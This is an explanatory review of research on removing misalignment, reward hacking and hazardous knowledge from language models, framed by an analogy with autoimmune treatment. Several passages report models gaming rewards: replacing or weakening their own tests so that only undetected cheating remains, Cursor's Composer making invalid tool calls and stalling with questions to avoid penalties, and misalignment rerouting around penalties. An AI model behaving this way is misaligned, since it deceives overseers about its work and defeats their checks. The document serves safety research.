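If one feature that rises with misalignment goes from 2.0 to 2.5, and one that falls with misalignment goes from 1.0 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34. If they moved the other way, to 1.5 and 1.2, the penalty would be zero. The penalty is one-sided, so the model can become less misaligned than the original without being penalised.

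The researchers found features using only bad financial advice, then tested the method on six kinds of harmful training data, including bad health, legal and career advice. At one setting of λ, emergent misalignment was on average 93% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Performance on the training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points.

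That is a demanding test because the task was to give bad advice in one field, and the model had to keep this habit without letting it spread. Across the six kinds of data, *BLOCK-EM* reports a better balance between these two aims than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Developers might want to keep a useful skill from data that also teaches something harmful, though they would rarely want to preserve bad advice.

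### Why the misalignment came back

The main results came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They considered three explanations: the features might have changed meaning, later layers might have learned to produce misalignment despite the penalty, or other features at the same layer might have taken over.

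After the longer training, the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes a general change in the features' meaning less likely, though a few could still have changed.

The penalty at layer 20 affects only the weights up to that layer, so training could still change the later layers in ways that bypassed it. To test this, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier ones. Misalignment still returned, so it can come back without changes to the later layers, though such changes might contribute when those layers are also trained. In the shorter runs, freezing them had improved the trade-off between misalignment and incoherence, with misalignment falling from 38% to 3% and almost no increase in incoherent answers.

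They then copied activations from the original model into the model whose misalignment had returned. Replacing the prompt's activations reduced misalignment much more when done in earlier layers than in later ones. Replacing only the layer 20 activations for each token the model wrote eliminated misalignment without making the answers less coherent. The signal that caused the misalignment must have passed through layer 20, despite the penalty there. Because this test replaced all of the layer's activations, it could not show which features carried the signal.

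A new search at layer 20 found other features that could now produce misalignment. When the researchers repeated the long training and penalised both the old and new features, misalignment stayed lower. Together, these results are good evidence that training had rerouted the behaviour through features the first penalty did not cover.

This kind of penalty encourages rerouting. Suppose that raising a penalised feature by *d* lowers the task loss by *bd*. The total change in loss, −*bd* + λ*d*², is smallest at *d* = *b*/(2λ), so a larger λ shrinks the change in the feature but never eliminates it. A feature outside the chosen set can lower the task loss by the same amount without any penalty. That feature may take longer to develop, which would explain why training looked safe after one epoch but not after several.

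Another option is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and checked them every five steps. Only two consistently became misaligned, both with more than 200 billion weights. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. In two of those runs, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment meant learning only 75% or 87% of the task.

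The checkpoints were safe in the sense that misalignment was not yet statistically significant, so a small amount could have gone unnoticed. Early stopping also helps only when the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned. In the experiments with medical data, misalignment was harder to separate from the training task. And a company that trains one model through many stages cannot stop every time the model has learned most of a task.

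### Holding a subspace out of training

Nadaf made the closest direct comparison between preventing a behaviour and removing it afterwards. Nadaf used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and data that make it broadly misaligned, such as risky financial advice.

Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model write an answer to a question and then read that answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model took the writer to be like. The differences from four subjects gave a subspace of up to four directions at each of three layers, where the activations have 5,120 dimensions.

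If *Q* is a matrix whose columns are these directions, at right angles and of length one, then

*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

removes everything that lies along them. This is the projection that deletes a single direction, extended to several. Nadaf applied it at every step of fine-tuning and switched it off before testing the model.

| Where and when Nadaf removed the subspace | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
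|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal |
| Random subspace of the same size, throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% | 27.7% with no removal |
| Weight gradient, throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Activations, only when using the finished model | 36% fewer | Finished model with no removal |

The first and last rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in when the projection was applied to the subspace. The projection prevented all the misalignment that the test could detect when applied during training, but removed about a third (margin of error 17% to 52%) when applied afterwards. By then, the fine-tuned model could evidently produce most of its misaligned answers without the subspace.

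The gradient result shows that where the projection acts also matters. In that experiment, the model could still use the subspace in its calculations, but training could not directly change the weights that write to it. Misalignment developed as usual. Since the subspace existed before fine-tuning, training may have made the model activate it by changing the weights in other directions. This experiment trained fewer weight matrices than the others did, so it is comparable only with its own control.

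Nadaf then tried three edits to the weights after training. One was meant to delete the harmful disposition but keep the general ability to portray a bad person. It reduced the ability more than the disposition, though neither reduction was clear. Another subtracted the part of fine-tuning's weight changes that lay in the subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the total, and removing it did not make the model less misaligned.

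The last edit stopped a set of weight matrices from writing to the subspace. Nadaf then added the misaligned direction back to the activations in increasing doses. A model that had lost the disposition should have needed a larger dose before it began to favour misaligned answers, but the edited model responded at the same dose as before. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the one that the edit had cleared. The edit had only appeared to remove the subspace. This was not regrowth, because no training had taken place in between.

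These failures do not prove that editing after training can never work. All three edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way, and that method apparently missed the weights through which fine-tuning had mostly changed the model's behaviour. Nadaf identified a better candidate set of weights but did not edit it after training. The three tests also measured the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers, not how often it gave them.

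### Why the projection held and the penalty did not

In *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment returned as training went on. Nadaf trained for a second epoch with the projection in place and found misalignment in 0.024% of answers, compared with 25.3% without it. The two studies' results may differ for several reasons.

The projection is a hard constraint that sets the chosen part of the activations to exactly zero, regardless of the training data, and blocks the gradient from passing back through those directions. A penalty only discourages the model from using them. But under a hard constraint the model can still use other directions, and *BLOCK-EM* found that other features had replaced the blocked ones. So the use of a hard constraint is probably not the whole explanation.

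Coverage may matter more. Nadaf's subspace came from four subjects and acted at three layers, while the penalty covered 20 features at one layer. If most ways of becoming misaligned depend on a general representation of what the writer is like, removing it at several layers would leave fewer alternatives. In support of this, Nadaf reports that the projection also prevented misalignment from a different harmful dataset, about extreme sports.

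The projection may have stopped the model from learning the harmful lesson at all, which is the least reassuring possibility. The model gave bad advice in its training subject 90.2% of the time without the projection and 0% of the time with it. A model that has not learned to give reckless financial advice has nothing to generalise to other subjects. *BLOCK-EM*, by contrast, kept most of the bad advice, so training continued to strengthen something close to the behaviour the method was meant to block.

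Nadaf points out that the two measurements are not independent, since both used the same scale of how aligned an answer was, so anything that made every answer more aligned would have lowered both. The projection may have removed a harmful disposition or the more general ability to portray a bad character, and Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish the two. The difference would matter to a company that wants its model to write convincing villains.

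The model might also have learned to give the bad advice only while the projection is on. Turning the projection off for the test would then hide what the model had learned, much as removing an inoculation prompt can. Testing the model with the projection on, and then training it further with the projection off, would help to settle this.

The two studies used different models, data and tests, and two epochs is not a long time. To find out what made the difference, someone would need to apply a penalty and a projection to the same directions in separate copies of the same model, and train each copy until the method either failed or clearly held. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a related method that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, gives some reason for optimism. It also deletes directions during training, and it reduced misalignment about tenfold in two other models while preserving more task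 performance than early stopping did.

### Protecting a model from later training

All these methods require control over later training. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives that up, because anyone can then fine-tune the model. Even inside a company, one team may not know what another will train the model to do.

Jose and Stastny tested whether changing a model's beliefs could protect it in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. If belief worked like an inoculation prompt, learning to cheat should no longer have made the model misaligned.

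Cheating models that had read the documents were more misaligned than those that had not, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. When they used documents to create a new association, between cheating and certain ethical views, that association did carry over into later training. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change it.

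Other researchers try to make unlearning itself harder to reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes methods that look for weights whose neighbours have also forgotten the unwanted material. Instead of minimising the unlearning loss L(θ) alone, they minimise

max L(θ + δ), over all changes δ up to a chosen size.

A short round of relearning changes the weights only slightly. If every small change leaves the loss low, relearning has to go further before the material returns. The survey reports that this approach can match more compute-intensive methods, which simulate an attacker's training during unlearning. It still protects only against changes up to roughly the chosen size.

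Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at which changes relearning reverses. The activations for a set of texts vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly alters the few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified analysis, the share reversed after *T* steps is

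1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variance along the direction and *c* is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of a change along one direction, it has reversed only 4.5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore removed the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. This concentrates the changes in the minor directions. They also tried an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. They used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining Llama-3.1-8B on some of the unlearned questions about hacking and testing it on the others. The original model had answered 57.6% correctly.

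| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Minor directions in the loss | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Dominant directions removed from the gradient | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Relative to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, retraining restored nearly all the lost knowledge after standard unlearning but only about a fifth after the combined method. Most of the improvement came from the earlier technique, and the new one helped much more in combination than alone. The combined method also left general knowledge almost unchanged, at 64.7% compared with 65.1%.

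This is better evidence of removal than a low score straight after unlearning, but it covers only one kind of later training, and someone could train for longer or use different data. The study also tested knowledge, not harmful behaviour. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a model from acquiring a forbidden capability in the first place.

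### Suppression at every use

Developers can also leave a harmful tendency in the weights and suppress it whenever the model runs. They can subtract a persona vector from the activations, project out a subspace, or block bad answers with a filter. This resembles the plasma exchange that the woman with myasthenia had every three weeks. Suppression can work for as long as it continues, but it doesn't remove the source of the behaviour.

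Tang, Murillo and colleagues found that subtracting the vector at each use brought flattery and invented facts below 6% in all three models. However, when they suppressed invented facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the coherence of its answers fell to 40%. They tested subtraction on the original models, which had few of these habits to begin with, so the results do not show how well it works on a trait that training has strengthened. Nadaf's projection is a more realistic test because it was applied to a model trained on harmful data, and it removed only a third of the misalignment. Anthropic also found that steering after training made its models less capable, which was one of its reasons for developing preventative steering.

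*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) explains that developers can build a projection into the weight matrices, but not a fixed vector. Building in a projection protects the model from later training no better than other edits do. The paper reports that fine-tuning can restore the behaviour without reversing the edit, which again suggests that the model learns to produce the behaviour in another way.

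Developers who suppress the behaviour at each use can at least reapply the suppression after every round of training. They would have to check each time that the direction they suppress still controls the behaviour, because the behaviour may depend on something else after training. They also have to control how people run the model, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the suppression out.

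## Rebuilding a model without the behaviour

Unlearning, corrective fine-tuning and ablation all start from the weights of the model that misbehaved, so traces of the old behaviour can survive. A developer can instead train a new model from random weights on data that does not contain the behaviour, which leaves no traces for later training to revive. But the new model can still learn the behaviour if later training rewards or demonstrates it, much as the new B cells that grow after CAR T-cell treatment might still come to attack an antigen that is still in the body.

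Training from scratch is expensive, and someone has to find the unwanted material in an enormous body of text. Distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, can avoid most of that search.

### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether perfect behaviour protects a model from relearning. They trained a small model (100 million weights) on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then used the English-only model to teach two students, one that started as the bilingual model and one that started from random weights.

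Both students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. It is zero only when the two agree on every token. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37.

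The loss fell almost to zero for both students. The researchers then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and compared the models using the rate at which each learned fastest. The student that had previously been trained on Korean relearned it quickly. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never been trained on Korean. The pattern was the same for a larger model that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

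The two students had the same teacher and almost the same outputs. They differed only in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must have come from the old weights. This is a problem for any test that compares only outputs. An unlearned model could be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data, the standard Yoon and colleagues propose, and still keep the ability in a form that a little training restores.

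*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses distillation without replacing the weights. The teacher is the original model with an added instruction to respond as if it had never known about a subject, such as Harry Potter. The student is the same model without the instruction, and training on as few as 100 questions teaches it to refuse. This takes little training, and a user cannot undo it by removing the instruction. But the student keeps its old weights, so it may also keep the knowledge.

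### Suppressing the teacher first

A developer who wants to remove an ability rarely has a teacher that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues approximated one by applying unlearning methods to a trained model. They tried gradient ascent balanced by training on text to keep, representation misdirection, and entropy maximisation, which trains a model to assign equal probability to all tokens when it reads unwanted text. These methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data.

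Entropy maximisation lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. A student model with random weights then learned to copy the outputs of this altered model, the teacher, on the original training text, which needed no further labels. The text still contained multiplication problems, but the teacher no longer gave higher probability to the right answers, so its outputs on those problems contained nothing useful for the student to learn.

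The suppressed teachers relearned the behaviour quickly, but their students took much longer, and some were almost as slow as models trained on perfectly filtered data. Representation misdirection in arithmetic gave the weakest result. Its teacher still answered 6.8% of the unwanted problems correctly and only 62% of the others, so the student was trained on worse outputs.

A student copies whatever its teacher does on the distillation text. If a teacher misbehaves only in certain contexts, the student will probably learn the misbehaviour from text that includes those contexts, but may never learn it from text that leaves them out.

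### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

In these experiments, the student trained for as many steps as the original model had, which would be very expensive for a large model. Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights θ and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to remove and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20, or 0.212. Setting both α and β to 1 replaces the weights completely.

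Training continued until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities it was meant to keep, or had gone through the training data once. More damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 gave noticeable protection, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered less, and shrinking the old weights alone could also work. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute.

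The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. If they are right, a longer repair would recover more of the lost knowledge but save less computation.

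### Filtering the original training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data.

Another model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the total compute.

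A model can score 46% on the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the filtered models without showing the options together. In this second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their knowledge of other subjects did not appear to decline.

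The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only after training. One such protection, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it reads hazardous text. It quickly failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

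This is good evidence that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover, but they could still learn. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so someone who could afford it could probably afford more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The benchmark and document collection they used cost over $200,000 to make and are fairly harmless.

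Anyone can get around the filter by putting the information in the prompt. In one test, each of 1,000 questions came with a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still read a text and use it. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text from any source. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

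This weakness matters most when a model can search the web. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. A company that keeps its weights private could even use the weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents.

Filtering may also work less well on harmful tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which developers filtered toxic text out of the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Knowledge is probably easier to filter because a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. Deception is more like these tendencies, so the success of filtering in biology may not carry over to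 it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used filtering to limit the hacking ability of a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these precautions.

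The previous model had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points, and filtering prevented 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. That may understate the effect, because the unfiltered version was close to the maximum score. Measured by failures instead, filtering doubled the rate from 9.5% to 19%.

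Most of the improvement probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Maier (2026) also concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was built on the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it kept whatever the base had already learned about hacking, and the case does not test rebuilding a model from random weights.

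Any filter on training data has trouble with an ability that a model can assemble from harmless parts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) give the example of biological weapons in *Gradient Routing*. A model might learn enough from general biology to help make one, and a filter broad enough to prevent that would leave the model useless for biology.

### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues proposed training on the unwanted material but controlling where in the network the model learns it. They set aside some weights, θ_F, to delete later, and keep the rest, θ_K. On an example labelled as unwanted, the training step in its simplest form is

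θ_F → θ_F − η*g*_F, with θ_K unchanged,

where *g*_F is the part of the gradient that belongs to θ_F. After training, they delete θ_F.

Training an unwanted skill into weights that are later deleted can work even when many unwanted examples have no label. Suppose the skill has strength *k* in the weights to keep and *f* in the weights to delete, and the loss on an unwanted example is ½(*k* + *f* − 1)². Labelled examples have already raised *f* to 0.9, while *k* is still 0. Unlabelled examples then train both parts equally, so each part closes half of the remaining gap of 0.1, and *k* rises only to 0.05. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, there would be no separate weights to learn the skill, and the same unlabelled examples would eventually raise *k* to 1.

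Researchers tested routing on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to write stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of this ability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories. However, routing also made the model worse at other stories.

In a larger model, the researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology. After deleting the chosen neurons, they retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and then on two hazardous texts. Its loss on hazardous biology was still 0.182 higher than before deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed items out of the measurement lowered the hazardous biology increase only to 0.171, so the deletion had affected more than those items.

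Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text the model needed to match an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Representation misdirection after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
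| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Improved gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

The model trained with routing resisted relearning as well as the one trained with the strictest filter, and had more knowledge of neighbouring subjects for the same loss of biology knowledge. Routing made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

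Companies may also want to offer a sensitive ability to only some customers. With filtering, they would have to train a separate model for each combination of abilities. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, so one training run replaced five.

When only half of the training data had labels, deleting the modules left the model about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. In tests with complete labels, on models of up to five billion weights, removal worked better in the larger models. But the researchers tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they warn that perhaps no method can cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily.

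### Routing cheating into a removable part

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking. They froze the weights of Qwen3-8B and added two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to delete. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it also wrote the test that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by swapping in an easier problem. A monitor detected only the first kind.

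When the researchers lowered the reward for cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. Similarly, training with the *BLOCK-EM* penalty led the model to use features that the penalty did not cover.

With routing, the monitor only determined which neurons learned from an answer and did not affect the reward. During training, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the second set of neurons, the model hardly cheated in any way, and its solve rate on a version of the task that made cheating impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The improvement depended on the routing, because the model still cheated about 22% of the time when the researchers trained both sets on every answer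 and then deleted one.

The undetected kinds of cheating never took hold, probably because the model was already earning full reward by replacing the test, so other tricks would have added little. This protection would fail if the monitor missed the easiest trick. Routing can also fail when the model cheats so often that it produces no honest answers to learn from, or when useful skills end up in the neurons that developers delete.

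Ward and colleagues did not rebuild the model, so routing could keep out only what the new training would have added. The faulty reward also stays in place, so further training without routing could bring the cheating back.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student model can sometimes pick up a trait that does not appear in its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on the numbers alone, the student sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in two smaller open models. A filter for harmful content would miss data like this.

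In the original experiments, the trait generally passed only between models that shared the same starting weights. A simplified calculation helps to explain why. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference in outputs changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

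η|*J*Δ|²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any text therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights, including the changes that produced the trait.

A student with random weights is not close to its teacher, so this argument does not apply to it. Students that keep some or all of the teacher's weights, as in UNDO and *DUET*, are probably more exposed. The fine-tuning method may also matter. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. That explanation may not apply to the GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

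Lee and colleagues tested whether their student models could recover a language, arithmetic or hazardous knowledge, but not whether a habit such as deception could pass from teacher to student. A developer who used distillation to remove such a habit would need to test the student for it, even if the distillation text contained no examples of it.

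## Where the comparison between patients and models holds and breaks

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse called the points where two things match the positive analogy, the points where they differ the negative analogy, and the points nobody has settled yet the neutral analogy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, gas molecules and billiard balls both have mass, but only the balls have a colour. Whether molecules collide in the same way as balls is a neutral point until someone checks. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen, but its neutral points turned out to be differences for atoms with more than one electron.

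The number of similarities is a poor measure of an analogy's strength. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Hesse required a causal link between the known similarities and the inferred one. She also rejected an analogy if the two things differed in something essential. For example, she held that physicists' comparison of heat to a fluid failed once they found that heat is not conserved. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, starts from the intended conclusion and asks which differences would undermine it. Here, the conclusion is that removing something harmful gives only temporary relief while its source remains active.

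*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) also compares AI safety with immunology, but it treats the immune system as a model of good defence. It suggests that AI developers learn from how the immune system adapts to new threats and avoids attacking the body. In autoimmune disease, by contrast, the immune system causes the harm.

### Five correspondences

| Patient | Model | Match | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
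| Autoantibody in the blood | Harmful output | Moderate | Doctors and developers can remove either without changing its source. Antibody builds up, but outputs do not. |
| Antibody in the tissues | Behaviour confined to some contexts | Weak | Both make a test straight after removal look too good. Antibody flows back unaided, but the behaviour needs a cue. |
| Plasma cells and memory B cells | Weights | Moderate | Student models that kept old weights relearned faster than students with random ones. The same weights also support useful skills. |
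| Antigen and helper T cells | Training signal | Strong | Corrected models relapsed much more on examples of the old behaviour than on unrelated text. |
| Immunosuppression | Training-time suppression | Moderate | Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment for two epochs, but misalignment returned despite the *BLOCK-EM* penalty. |

The parallel between antigen and training signal has the best support. Besides their cheating models, He and colleagues studied a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Corrective fine-tuning cut its misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised them to 14.8%. In a separate test, training a corrected model on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 3.6% to 0.9%.

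*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar contrast in reinforcement learning. Two models practised programming on tasks that rewarded cheating, then faced problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. One cheated 52% of the time and the other 13%. After practice on ordinary programming tasks, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. However, both models lied more often on a separate test after the ordinary practice, with rates rising from about 18% to 25% and 23%.

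The weakest match is between antibody in the tissues and behaviour that appears only in some contexts. A doctor can detect the tissue reserve by repeating the same blood test a few days later, but a developer who repeats the same prompts will keep getting a clean result. The developer needs different prompts to find the behaviour, and may not know which ones.

A harmless habit in OpenAI's models showed several of these correspondences at once. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the models mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit also spread to other styles. Gizmodo's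 *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking because the company retired the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Retiring the personality had removed most of the goblin mentions, but the training signal had probably already affected the next model. OpenAI made these changes at about the same time, so the case cannot show how much each one helped.

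### Counting training steps instead of days

A patient makes antibody every day. A model's weights change only when somebody trains it, so its clock has to count training steps.

Suppose again that a model's probability of cheating, *p*, depends on a score *s*. A developer fine-tunes the model on a mixture in which a share *q* of the examples show cheating. As before, a cheating example raises *s* by η(1 − *p*), while an honest one lowers it by η*p*. The average change per step is therefore

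Δ*s* = η*q*(1 − *p*) − η(1 − *q*)*p* = η(*q* − *p*).

The first term is the push from the harmful training signal, and the second is the push from the correction. If 20% of the examples show cheating and the model cheats 1% of the time, the pushes are 0.198η and 0.008η, so cheating increases. If the model cheats 90% of the time, they are 0.02η and 0.72η, so cheating decreases. The two pushes balance at a cheating rate of 20%, wherever the model started. Similarly, an antibody level settles where production equals breakdown, no matter how much a doctor has removed.

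The formula Huang and colleagues derived gives the same balance, apart from a constant factor, for a model with only one good and one bad answer. Their experiments are consistent with this. When they reversed the training, models quickly returned to their original behaviour regardless of how long the first round had lasted, whether that round had made them safer or misaligned.

Hesse called a match between equations a formal analogy, and such a match may not support any further conclusions. "Has the same colour as" and "is congruent with" obey the same logical rules, but this gives no reason to think that line segments behave like coloured objects in other ways. The equations for patients and models are more useful because their terms describe similar causes. In both, one process raises the level of the harmful substance or behaviour, another lowers it, and removal changes the level without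 changing either process.

The equations also differ because the body breaks antibody down, whereas a learned behaviour does not decay. A drug that only stops production will therefore eventually lower the antibody level. If a developer removes the cheating examples from the data but adds no honest ones, both terms are zero and the model keeps cheating as often as before. This may be why filtering works better before a model learns a behaviour than afterwards.

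When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on a flawed reward, its rate of cheating has no balance point below 100%, so it keeps rising. After removal, the rate can exceed its earlier level just because training continued, whereas in a patient whose antibody level was steady before plasma exchange, an overshoot means that production has increased.

Without training steps, a model's weights cannot regrow the behaviour. By Bartha's standard, this difference from patients is critical for predicting what a frozen model will do next month. It matters much less for a model still in training, and some models are rarely frozen for long. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours.

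Cursor's model Composer learned to exploit its reward at least twice. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward did not penalize code the model hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures, and the second by changing the reward. If Cursor had trained the habits away without changing the reward, the fix would probably have lasted only a few updates.

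### Checkpoints, copies and released weights

Developers save checkpoints of a model's weights at intervals during training and can return to any of them. A checkpoint from before a behaviour began doesn't contain that behaviour, but returning to it also loses every useful skill the model has learned since. Doctors can't return a patient's immune system to an earlier state. CAR T-cell treatment comes closest, but the B cells that return afterwards are new.

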